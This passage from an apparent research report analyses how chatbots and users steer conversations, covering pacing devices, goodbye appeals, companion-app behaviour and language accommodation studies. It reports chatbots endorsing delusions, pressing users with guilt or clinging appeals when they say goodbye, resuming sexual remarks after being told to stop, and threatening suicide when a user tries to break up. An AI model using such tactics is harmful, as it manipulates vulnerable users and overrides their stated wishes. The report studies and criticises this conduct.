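Mehta and colleagues test for influence more directly, though they study delusions rather than romance. They compared a statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other with one that leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted much better (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). This counts against the idea that these chatbots only echoed their users, though something the model omits, such as a change of topic, could account for part of the difference. Chatbots also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of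 their messages, compared with 15.3% for users, but this doesn't show that the chatbots led, since a follower can be more emphatic than the person it follows. Tests with simulated users can give stronger evidence of influence because researchers control one side of the conversation.

### "Why are you trying to be me?"

A story of change can also bother people who are in no danger of delusion. In the summer of 2024, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues asked 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience (*Rewriting the Self*, 2026). GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique that replaces harsh thoughts with more balanced ones. "I failed" might become "I am learning".

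| Measure | Average change after reading the rewrite | Share of people who moved that way |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 61% |
| Intensity of emotion (1 to 10) | −1.39 | 75% |
| Fits the person I want to be (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 54% |
| Fits the person I am now (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 68% |
| Feels like my own text (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 79% |

The study had no comparison group, so some of the relief may have come from writing the account or from the passing of time. Some loss of ownership was also bound to happen because people were comparing their own writing with text GPT-4o had produced. The interviews reveal more about what bothered them.

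One participant, shown solutions written as "I" sentences, wanted to ask, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another said this felt like "putting words in my mouth" but would accept ideas from a separate voice, "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". A third complained that the rewrite had smoothed over the "jagged parts" of a tense story and given it a happy ending. One man, whose visa status kept him from visiting his family, called a line about finding ways to stay connected "empty talk".

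The participant who missed the jagged parts would have found new perspectives easier to accept in the second person, and gave "You've come this far" as an example. A4 is nearly the same, but "Look how far we've come" makes Sam one of the travellers and implies that Sam sees the journey the same way. Saying "we" means speaking partly for the user, so it may cause some of the same discomfort as a false "I". Yang and colleagues didn't test "we", but a simple experiment could check this guess by changing only the pronoun.

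These people also had an advantage over Sam because they could strike out words and edit the rewrite. In a chat, the user has to object, and many people won't correct a kind message.

### When people want the story

Some of the same participants found the rewrites helpful. One said that reading the text aloud sounded like promising to act. Another felt understood because the rewrite used "often", which fitted better than an absolute. People go to therapists and coaches because they want to change, and a good one may notice progress they have missed.

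Yao, Dong and Ji (2022) show how this can work in *Formulation and Clients' Agency in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, which examines 12 sessions with four clients at a mental health centre in China. They found 27 formulations, or therapist restatements of what a client had said, that bore on the client's ability to act and take responsibility. Eleven affirmed that ability, and 16 challenged the client's account. When a woman with depression said she had realized she could deal with her mood by herself, the therapist replaced "realized" with the stronger "had an epiphany". When a man with schizophrenia said the voices he heard got worse when he was alone, the therapist suggested that things were better when he was with friends or family. The man agreed only that they were "somewhat better", then gave his own examples, such as playing basketball.

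That small correction is a good sign, because the client scaled back the therapist's hopeful version to one he could believe and supplied the evidence himself. The analysis doesn't show whether this helped him recover faster. Yao and colleagues also warn that formulations that challenge the client can provoke resistance, because the therapist claims to know the client's mind better than the client does.

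The best argument for allowing chatbots to do this is that many people have nobody else to point out their progress. I find that persuasive for stories about the user, but only if the user came for help with changing.

 It is much weaker for stories about the chatbot, since a client gains little from hearing that the therapist is awakening.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to coach them for a ten-kilometre race and reports every run. After two months the chatbot writes, "In March you stopped after five minutes. Today you ran for forty," and the user replies, "I know!" The user supplied both facts, so the added share is zero, and the coaching frame is still the one the user chose. Story uptake is 100%, because the chatbot told the story first and the user agreed. Used alone, that measure would make the chatbot seem to be shaping how the user sees themselves. If the chatbot then writes, "You've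 outgrown the friends who never run," the added share rises sharply, and the remark goes beyond the coaching the user asked for.

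## Setting the pace, depth and end of a conversation

"First, tell me how it felt" probably did more than any story to move Sam from discussing the email to discussing feelings. It is a pacing device, a turn or phrase that sets the speed, depth, order or ending of a conversation. A pacing device may not mention the relationship, but using one presupposes a right to decide how the conversation goes.

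### Six kinds of pacing device

| Kind | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | "Take a breath." | Hold = chatbot replies after a request that neither fulfil it nor ask for something it needs |
| Ordering | "First, tell me…" | Precondition share = user requests before which the chatbot puts a step of its own ÷ all user requests |
| Deepening | "What's underneath that?" | Deepening share = chatbot requests for something more personal than the user has just offered ÷ all its requests for information |
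| Switching topic | "Enough about work. Seen any films?" | Switch share = topic changes that the chatbot started and the user followed ÷ all topic changes that the other party followed |
| Escalating intimacy | "I think I'm falling for you." | Escalation share = new levels of intimacy that the chatbot introduced ÷ all new levels |
| Delaying the end | "Before you go…" | Exit delay = messages the user sends after first saying goodbye |

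Coders could rate deepening on the three-point intimacy scale from the Kuki study. To rate escalation, they would need to agree on the levels beforehand, such as a pet name, a declaration of love and a title like "girlfriend". Users set the pace too ("Just give me the short version"), so analysts should calculate the shares for both parties.

In Sam's transcript, A2 and A3 combine several devices:

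| Turn | Words | Kind | Sam's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | "Shall we slow down" | slowing down | "I guess", then a renewed request |
| A2 | "before the email?" | ordering | the same |
| A3 | "First" | ordering | answers, and drops the email |
| A3 | "tell me how it felt" | deepening | "Bad, honestly" |
| A3 | "love" | escalating intimacy | no comment |

Hold is at least three replies (A2, A3 and A4), because the transcript ends before the chatbot writes the email. Sam asks for the email twice, and both times the chatbot puts something else first, so the precondition share is 100%. The deepening share is 50%, because the question "What happened?" is no more personal than what Sam had already offered. Exit delay can't be calculated because Sam never says goodbye.

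A high hold can also help the user. If Sam had written "Tell her she's an idiot and I quit", a friend might well have suggested slowing down before the email.

### Pacing and leading

Hypnotists use "pacing" in a different sense. In the 1970s, Richard Bandler and John Grinder studied the hypnotherapist Milton Erickson and described a technique they called pacing and leading. The hypnotist first describes what the person is already experiencing ("you can feel the chair beneath you") and then adds a suggestion ("and your eyes are getting heavy"). Agreeing with the true statements is supposed to make people more willing to accept the suggestion. A2 follows the same pattern, with "That hurts" followed by a proposal to slow down.

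The evidence for this sequence is weak. Clinical trials support hypnosis for some purposes, such as relieving pain, but they test whole treatments rather than this sequence alone. Bandler and Grinder also claimed that therapists build rapport by matching a client's sensory words, for example by answering "I see" with "look". The psychologist Christopher Sharpley reviewed the research on that claim in the 1980s and found little support for it. A chatbot that names a feeling before making a suggestion may be persuasive, but the hypnosis literature gives little reason to expect that.

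### A chatbot with a hidden strategy

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* is the most detailed study of how it feels when a chatbot sets the pace. In the summer of 2025, 22 adults chatted with Day, the persistently questioning chatbot mentioned earlier, for an average of 26 days. They had to complete only eight five-minute sessions, but each person chatted for more than three hours on average, for a total of about 192 sessions and 75 hours.

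At the start of each session, one language model read the person's whole chat history and wrote a profile, a list of shared memories and some goals for the conversation. A second model then wrote Day's replies with these notes in its prompt. The notes followed one of two strategies, which the researchers kept secret until the end. Under the "vertical" strategy, Day pressed for depth on a few topics, and under the "horizontal" one, it kept switching to new topics.

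Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of its questions. One felt "pushed" and wanted time to catch her breath. She tried to steer away from law school, but Day kept returning to it. Another complained that horizontal Day changed the subject "every 5 answers" and that vertical Day "doesn't know when to stop".

Four participants liked it when Day took the initiative, and one said it had helped when Day changed the subject while she was venting. She said ChatGPT just agreed with her and let her spiral. Twelve participants acted on Day's suggestions. One went to a bookshop with his girlfriend, and others stopped to meditate in the middle of a chat.

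Several people took back the lead. One began asking Day questions because "I want to be the one that starts a topic". Another refused to answer and asked something else, "so that he would work for me, not me for him". A third switched to giving commands, treating Day as a tool. A fourth ended a session after ten messages because Day had annoyed her.

In the interviews, participants reread their own chats, then read excerpts from other people's, and finally saw the notes behind Day's replies. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. Twelve wanted controls of their own, such as a way to tell Day not to change the topic until they were ready.

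People can feel that they have set the pace of a conversation when the chatbot would have behaved the same way regardless. One participant believed that Day had "learned" not to dig deeper, but then discovered that horizontal Day never dug deeper with anyone.

### The three-by-four framework

The researchers sorted what people said in the interviews by who had agency (the person, the chatbot or both together) and by four aspects of it. Intention means forming a goal, execution means acting on it, adaptation means adjusting to the other party, and delimitation means setting limits. These are some of their examples:

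| Aspect | Person | Chatbot | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | wants to choose the topic | pursues a topic | a shared interest sets the goal |
| Execution | ends the chat when bored | "railroaded" the talk onto other paths | talks some sense into the person |
| Adaptation | copies Day's exclamation marks | matches the person's energy | turns critical when asked to |
| Delimitation | objects to claims of making coffee | makes the person feel they have hurt it | talk goes where it wouldn't with a person |

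The framework separates different aspects of "control", such as intention and success. The woman who couldn't escape law school had a clear intention, but her attempts to act on it failed.

It is less useful for deciding who led. The researchers conclude that the two parties construct agency together, but their coding rules partly guarantee this result. If a participant changed their behaviour in response to Day, coders recorded both an action by the person and shared agency. The trip to the bookshop therefore counts as shared, although Day suggested it and the participant went, which this report would call a bid by the chatbot and uptake by the user.

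The study measured perceived control, because the coders worked from interviews rather than from the 75 hours of chat. They settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate inter-rater agreement. Applying measures like switch share to the chat logs could show whether the people who felt pushed followed Day's topic changes more often than they changed the topic themselves.

The comparison between strategies is also weak, because the strategy people got depended on the date. Day pressed for depth until 22 July, switched topics until 22 August and then pressed for depth again. Eighteen people experienced both strategies, but they also knew Day better by the time the strategy changed. Both versions also shared a basic prompt that told Day to press people who gave short answers, to say when it was bored and to change boring topics. Some of the behaviour that people attributed to one strategy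 was probably common to both.

### Companions that keep the conversation going

Day's users had agreed to chat for a few weeks as part of an experiment. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had chosen a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. The participants used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, or general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The research is described as a diary study, but the diary material was mostly screenshots that 13 participants picked from past chats.

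Participants described chatbots that kept them talking by asking another question whenever the conversation might have ended. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to say more about how he felt now and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. When another participant left for school, the companion said it wanted a full report that night, which ended that conversation and set a time for the next.

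Some chatbots claimed to need the user. When the student who had left for school wrote that he was tired of studying and asked how his companion was, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then had to deal with the worry it expressed instead of his own tiredness. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him.

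Sometimes the chatbot started the escalation. One woman's chatbot wrote an essay for her and added a thank-you to "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. In another case, a man invited a story about living with his companion but had them sleep in separate rooms, and the companion wrote herself into his bed.

Refusals didn't always work. A woman told her chatbot companion to stop making sexual remarks while they were pretending to have dinner. He apologised and then started again, so he would score above zero on persistence, the measure used earlier for pet names. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. Another user had based the character on one from a novel who has a mental illness, so the threat may reflect the character more than the app. It still frightened her, and she is reluctant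 to try such a relationship again.

These accounts show that chatbots can make the first move, but not how often they do. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and mostly saw excerpts that participants had chosen. They write that the companions ended nearly every exchange with a follow-up question, but establishing that would require whole chat histories. Interviews with users also can't show that companies designed the behaviour for profit, although one case suggests a motive. A woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay.

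### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

The end of a conversation is easier to study because a goodbye marks when the user wants to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets, and they were more likely to do so in longer conversations. Exit delay can't be measured in most conversations because the user stops typing without saying goodbye.

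The researchers then tested six companion apps with 200 short conversations each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side for four exchanges, followed by a scripted goodbye. Two people judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of conversations, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The average without Flourish is 37.4%, though an earlier abstract gives 43%.

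The most common tactic, used in about a third of these replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also said that leaving would hurt them, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back. In a few replies, they ignored the goodbye. The rates date from 2025 and come from chats in which the user and chatbot had little prior contact, so they may differ for current versions or for people who have used an app for months.

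To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. Each person then sent a prewritten goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a similar reply and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

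| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

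All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The abstract gives the largest effect as "up to 14×", but the average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16. Both ratios are large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral farewell. The most effective appeal added only about three messages and 80 seconds.

"One more thing" was also the least offensive appeal. People who read it did not want to quit the app any more than people who read a neutral farewell, although they rated it as more manipulative. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after reading it, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five appeals. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. According to the abstract for a 2026 talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they suspect manipulation.

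Most people who stayed to reply to an appeal didn't accept that Jessie had any right to keep them. The researchers read 250 of these conversations, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one answered the arm-grabbing reply by offering to come back after eight in the evening.

The choice of neutral farewell probably makes the appeals look stronger than they are. "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites the reply "What is it?". People might also have stayed to answer a harmless question, such as "Did you find this useful?", so comparing the appeals with one would show how much the emotional pressure adds. Participants were also paid, and they said goodbye because the experiment told them to.

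Another experiment, with 1,160 people, is relevant to pacing and leading because it compared goodbyes after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. If the appeal to curiosity ("one more thing") needed rapport to work, it should have kept people longer after the longer chat, but there was no significant difference. Ten extra minutes is little time to build a relationship, though, and an appeal to guilt may depend more on closeness than an appeal to curiosity does.

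### Whether the power to leave outweighs the rest

A user can always stop a chatbot that pushes too hard by closing the app. If this were enough to put the user in control, the other measures would matter little. Some evidence suggests that it is. Even the most effective goodbye appeal kept people for less than two minutes on average, and 6 of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had ended their relationships, including the woman whose companion threatened suicide.

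But having this power doesn't mean that people feel in control. The Day user who felt pushed could have left at any moment, but she wanted more agency during the conversation. She also hoped Day would have more agency over when it started and ended.

Who ends a conversation doesn't show who controlled the rest of it. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for help with a tax form, and each closes the app after an hour, with equal control over when to stop. The first had the form explained in the order they chose. The second ended up answering questions about their marriage, because each reply asked for a little more before returning to the form. Knowing that the chatbot delayed the first person's goodbye by two messages wouldn't explain this difference either, especially if it did so to point out a missing signature.

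The possibility of leaving affects frame control when it changes what happens earlier in the conversation. If Sam wrote "Draft the email or I'm closing this" and got a draft, the threat to leave would restore the service relationship. If Sam instead simply closed the app after A4, the chatbot's last definition of the relationship would go unanswered.

A user can end a conversation and still follow the chatbot's lead in the next one. The student whose companion said it wanted to hear about his day controlled when he left for school, but if he opened the next chat with a full report of his day, he would be taking up the companion's bid from the previous chat. Analysts should therefore record who ends a conversation separately from who controls the frame, and check whether the next conversation begins with the user's own topic or one the chatbot introduced earlier.

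## Who adapts their language to whom

When the student begins his next chat by giving the report his companion asked for, he is following its lead on what to talk about. People also pick up each other's ways of talking. A visitor who spends a week with Scottish relatives may start saying "wee", and two colleagues who email daily often end up using the same greeting. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles began studying such changes, starting with accents, and his work grew into communication accommodation theory.

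Accommodation means adjusting how one speaks in response to the other person. Speakers converge when they start to speak more like their partner and diverge when they speak less like them, as when a teenager answers a parent's slang in stiff, formal English. Carrying on as before is called maintenance. People converge to win approval or to make themselves understood, often without noticing, and they diverge to mark a difference.

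The theory also implies that the speaker with less power converges more. A trainee picks up the director's favourite phrases sooner than the director picks up the trainee's. If this held for chatbots, a program could tell who was in charge by counting small words, without anyone having to code bids. Researchers have made such counts and found that chatbots usually converge more than their users do, which may seem to show that the users are in charge.

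### Two measures of matching

Most of these studies count function words, such as "the", "we", "of" and "not", because people use them whatever the topic and rarely choose them deliberately. A dictionary called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorts them into categories. One common measure compares how much the two parties use a category:

Language style matching = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b + 0.0001)

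a and b are the percentages of each party's words in the category. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither party uses the category. Researchers often average the result over nine categories.

In the transcript, 9 of Sam's 29 words are personal pronouns (31.03%), as are 8 of the chatbot's 44 (18.18%). Dividing the difference between these percentages by their sum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.74 (1 − 12.85 ÷ 49.22), where 1 is a perfect match. Swapping the two percentages gives the same score, so the measure can't show who adapted to whom. If the score rose to 1 the next day, the chatbot might have moved up to Sam's 31% or Sam might have moved down to the chatbot's 18%.

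When messages are short, a single word can also change the score drastically. Two people who both happen to use no articles get a perfect score, but if one of them uses a single "the", the score drops to almost zero.

The second measure is directional. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words!*, developed it to study accommodation on Twitter. It works on whole messages and asks whether each one contains the marker, meaning any word from the category:

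Coordination score of B towards A = P(B uses a marker after A used it) − P(B uses it)

Suppose 40 of a user's 100 messages contain a quantifier, such as "some" or "many". The chatbot uses a quantifier in 30 of its 40 replies to those messages (75%) and in 60 of its 100 replies overall (60%), so its score is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The user uses a quantifier in 27 of their 60 replies to chatbot messages that contain one (45%) and in 40% of their messages overall, so their score is 0.05. On this marker, the chatbot adapts more to the user than the user does to the chatbot.

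The coordination score is informative only if some messages lack the marker. Every message in Sam's transcript contains a personal pronoun, so both parties score zero for pronouns. Sam uses articles only in U1 and U3, and the chatbot uses them only in A2. The chatbot's replies to U1 and U3 contain no articles, but one of its four replies overall does, so it scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. One of Sam's three replies contains an article, and it directly follows A2, so Sam scores 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

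By this measure, Sam converges and the chatbot diverges. The result depends on very few words, but they show Sam repeating the chatbot's phrase while rejecting its proposal. The chatbot asks about slowing down "before the email", and Sam replies, "I just need the email."

### Power on Wikipedia and in court

Early evidence that power affects accommodation came from small samples. The talk-show host Larry King adjusted his vocal pitch more to high-status guests than to others, and an analysis of the Watergate tapes covered only four speakers. In *Echoes of Power*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and justices of the US Supreme Court. They calculated coordination scores for eight categories of function word.

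The court results fitted the theory. Lawyers coordinated more towards justices than justices did towards lawyers, and more towards the Chief Justice than towards the other justices. They also coordinated more towards justices who went on to vote against them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues interpret this as an effect of dependence, since a lawyer most needs to persuade the justices who are inclined to disagree. Justices who voted against a lawyer also coordinated less towards that lawyer than sympathetic justices did.

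On Wikipedia, editors coordinated more towards administrators, who can block users and delete pages, than towards ordinary editors. But administrators also coordinated more towards other people than ordinary editors did, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Administrators win their position in an election, so the researchers could compare the same people before and after the vote. Beforehand, future administrators coordinated more than other editors, including candidates who went on to lose. After they won, they coordinated less, and other editors coordinated more towards them. Candidates who lost began to coordinate more after the vote.

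Power therefore seems to change how much a person converges, but people also have different baseline levels of convergence, and on Wikipedia those differences were large enough to hide the effect of power. Comparing a chatbot's score with a user's has the same weakness, since the chatbot may score high because it converges on everyone.

Message length could also explain findings like these, because longer messages contain more function words of every kind. When analysts control for length, the effect of power on this matching can disappear or reverse.

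### From incoherent bots to language models

*Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions* (Bhatt and Rios, 2021) uses the same coordination score to compare how people write to bots with how they write to each other. Its main data are 18,878 conversations between people and about 4,500 between people and chatbots entered in a competition. It also examines 369 conversations with two older bots that picked their replies from existing text.

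In the two sets of bot conversations reported in detail, people accommodated bots less than bots accommodated them on pronouns, but more on social words. When two people talked, they accommodated each other equally on average. People's accommodation also helped reveal whether they were talking to a bot. On unfamiliar datasets, a classifier using only people's accommodation scores averaged 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while one using the other party's words got 0.50, about the same as guessing.

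Bhatt and Rios attribute much of this to incoherent replies. One bot asked about hair colour after the subject had come up, then responded to the answer with "I know the feeling". The person wrote "What?", which has no "I" or "me" to match the bot's "I". The low coordination score here reflected confusion and had little to do with status. Current models rarely reply so incoherently, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

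*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, August 2025) reports a test of sixteen models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Each model took over one speaker's part in existing conversations from practice dialogues for English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. The researchers compared its replies with the original speaker's lines and with random lines from the same source. They compared function words using language style matching, a formula that doesn't show which speaker adapted to the other. In this test only the model could have adapted, because the other speaker's lines were already fixed.

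The models matched the previous message's function words significantly better than random lines did in 44 of 48 combinations of model and source. They matched the message's length more closely than the original human speaker had in 62.5% of combinations, and reused more of its words than the speaker had in 79.2%.

Some of this apparent convergence came from the formula. One large Llama model seemed to over-converge on quantifiers, but it used fewer of them than the original speakers did. The shortfall was similar whether the previous message contained a quantifier (28.6%) or not (24.1%). Most of the messages it answered contained none, so its replies often matched them by also containing none.

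Half of the models had only been trained to continue text, while the other half had received further training to act as assistants. The assistants generally converged less, although they repeated more names. Blevins and colleagues suggest that convergence comes from the earlier training, in which models learn from whole documents that mostly keep to one style. If so, a model matches a user's style for much the same reason that it would continue a recipe in the style of a recipe.

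### A friendly and a direct chatbot

These studies don't show whether a chatbot's style changes how people write. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in an experiment. People had up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with the help of NAVI, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned 155 people to a warm, encouraging version and 157 to a brief, businesslike one. Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot.

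The friendly NAVI wrote longer and more positive messages, but its users did not. The number and length of users' messages did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers also found no clear sign that people moved towards their own NAVI's overall style or picked up its positive words.

A second analysis found more matching. Across all the chats, people's use of a word category was correlated with NAVI's in 15 of 37 categories, including personal pronouns (0.31) and numbers (0.39). For conjunctions, the correlation was negative. But NAVI also read the users' messages, so a correlation can't show who adapted. If someone asked whether to turn left after two streets, both sides would soon be using numbers. The random assignment gives better evidence of the chatbot's influence, and it showed little influence.

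NAVI's style did affect people in other ways. People who used the friendly version found the embassy 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the direct version, and were more satisfied with the conversation. (People with written directions did best.) A chatbot can therefore influence what people do and feel without changing how they write, at least in a short task with a clear goal. Months with a companion app might have a different effect.

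### What ChatGPT logs show

The best evidence on adaptation in both directions at once comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) sampled up to 5,000 of these conversations in each of eight languages and calculated coordination scores for function words and for 100 common nouns. For comparison, Blevins also scored English conversations between people, taken from the practice dialogues in the earlier study and a technical support channel for Ubuntu, a computer operating system.

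| Who adapts to whom (English) | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in practice dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT coordinated about twice as much as its users on function words and three times as much on nouns. On average, it also coordinated more than users in each of the other seven languages. Users coordinated with ChatGPT about as much as people did with each other, so Blevins concludes that people accommodate ChatGPT as they would another person.

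The length of ChatGPT's replies may explain part of the gap between it and its users. Suppose that in 100 exchanges, the chatbot writes long messages and uses a quantifier in 90 of them, while the user writes short ones and uses a quantifier in 30. By chance, both would use one in 27 exchanges, but suppose both do so in 29. The chatbot's adaptation score is 29/30 − 0.90, or 0.067, while the user's is 29/90 − 0.30, or 0.022. The chatbot seems to adapt three times as much, even though both scores are based on the same overlap.

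This follows from the formula, which divides the extra overlap by how often the other party uses the marker. Dividing by 30 instead of 90 triples the result. Going by WildChat's figures, an English message and its reply together average roughly 430 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 28 in the practice dialogues. ChatGPT probably wrote most of those 430 tokens. Blevins compares the scores without adjusting for length, so the true gap could be much smaller.

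Much of the noun score may measure staying on topic. The nouns include "code" and "file", and a chatbot can hardly explain how to fix someone's code without using the word "code".

Another study of WildChat makes it less likely that length explains the whole gap. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, examined 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o. They compared the two parties' similarity to each other with their similarity to speakers from other conversations. Blevins notes that this different method produced a similar asymmetry.

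Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off, while users gradually converged on interpersonal pronouns over later turns. Blevins found no consistent rise in coordination over time. The two results can both be right, because a user who adapts by the same small amount at every turn has a flat coordination score but still ends up sounding more like the chatbot.

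The gradual change in pronouns matters more for the relational frame than the larger scores for nouns. Pronouns show who a conversation is about, and Chen and colleagues suggest that users may be changing how they present themselves. Topic-related words showed no similar trend, so a simple change of subject is a less likely explanation. Even so, users might write "you" more often because they have started asking the chatbot about itself or correcting its mistakes.

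### Giving language models a rank

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested the claim about power directly in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, using chatbots on both sides. They gave language models 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or justice and lawyer. They ran 1,270 conversations with six models, including some between two speakers with the same role.

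Their measure differs from the coordination score. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words to other principals and 4% of a teacher's words to other teachers. When the two talk to each other, the principal counts as coordinating if their rate is closer to 4%, and the teacher if theirs is closer to 1%. A speaker's score is the number of categories, out of eight, on which they coordinate.

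| Model | Lower-status speaker | Higher-status speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The lower-status speaker scored slightly higher with every model, as the theory predicts, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The high scores are also hard to interpret as accommodation. In the example, the principal counts as coordinating above 2.5% and the teacher below it. Both can do so only if the principal now uses more pronouns than the teacher, that is, if they have swapped styles. If they had met in the middle, they would not both score. The smaller Llama model's speakers average 7.1 and 6.7 out of 8, so they must have swapped on at least 5.8 categories on average. The GPT models' scores of about 4 are what a coin toss would give.

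In separate conversations, higher-status persuaders did succeed more often with all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Most of the models also reproduced the human link between status and the use of "we". So in these simulations, a speaker's rank could change its influence without a clear change in how much it converged. However, all the speakers were language models playing roles, with no real jobs at stake.

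### When a companion adapts on purpose

Developers can also instruct a chatbot to adapt its language to the user's. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 people chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. Kagami kept a steady, friendly style with about half of them. For the others, a program analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and gave Kagami instructions for matching them, for example by being more casual.

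People rated the steady version as more adaptive (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74). They also found it more satisfying, more personal and more human. Ratings of trust and rapport did not differ significantly.

The two versions matched their users about equally on average, so the experiment doesn't show that people dislike being matched. The main difference was that matching declined over the conversation with the steady version and held up better with the adaptive one. Brandt and Wang suspect that frequent changes of style made Kagami seem incoherent, but they didn't test this separately.

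The experiment also varied whether people could design a picture for Kagami. Those who designed one reported more rapport than those who picked a ready-made one, but not significantly more than those who had no picture. It is therefore also uncertain whether giving users a visible choice helps.

In a follow-up, *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) looked for a compromise between matching the user and keeping a stable persona. Brandt described the style of each message with eight numbers, for features such as informality and sentence length, then replayed logged conversations under different rules for updating the chatbot's style. The simplest rule copied the user's style at every turn. A hybrid rule moved the chatbot's style only part of the way towards the user's and limited the size of each step.

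| Rule | Match with the user | Similarity to its own previous turn | Similarity to its original persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user | 1.000 | 0.542 | 0.079 |
| Hybrid | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.106 |
| Never adapt | 0.079 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The hybrid rule made the chatbot 62% more stable from turn to turn and reduced matching by only 17%. It also cut sudden changes between formal and informal language from 25% of turns to 9%. In one example, a formal user suddenly switches to "lol ok nvm. u good?" The copying chatbot answers "yo im good!", while the hybrid one says "Haha" and then continues in ordinary English.

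These figures describe the style the rules specified, which real replies followed less closely. When Brandt replayed 25 conversations with actual models, the hybrid rule improved stability by 0.13 to 0.16 on the same scale, instead of 0.34.

The last column of the table matters more for control. The hybrid chatbot ended up almost as far from its original persona as the one that copied the user. A rule that closes a quarter of the remaining gap at each turn closes about three quarters of it after five turns, as long as the user's style stays the same. The developer sets how fast the chatbot's style changes, but the user's style determines where it ends up. This gives the user a lot of control over style, though not necessarily over the relationship.

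### Whether the party that converges more is weaker

One argument for treating the chatbot as the weaker party is that its company needs users to come back. Lawyers, who also depend on their listeners, coordinated their language most towards the justices they most needed to win over. Training that rewards replies people like could make the chatbot's style reflect the company's dependence, even if the chatbot has no desire for approval. Users' language converges towards ChatGPT's no more than towards another person's, so there is little sign that they treat it as a superior.

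In the comparison by Blevins and colleagues, models trained as assistants mostly converged less than models that had only learned to continue text. This counts against this argument, because the assistants should converge more if convergence came from learning to please people. Helping someone also doesn't seem to require convergence. People who gave Ubuntu help and people who asked for it had almost the same scores, even though those asking depended on the others for an answer.

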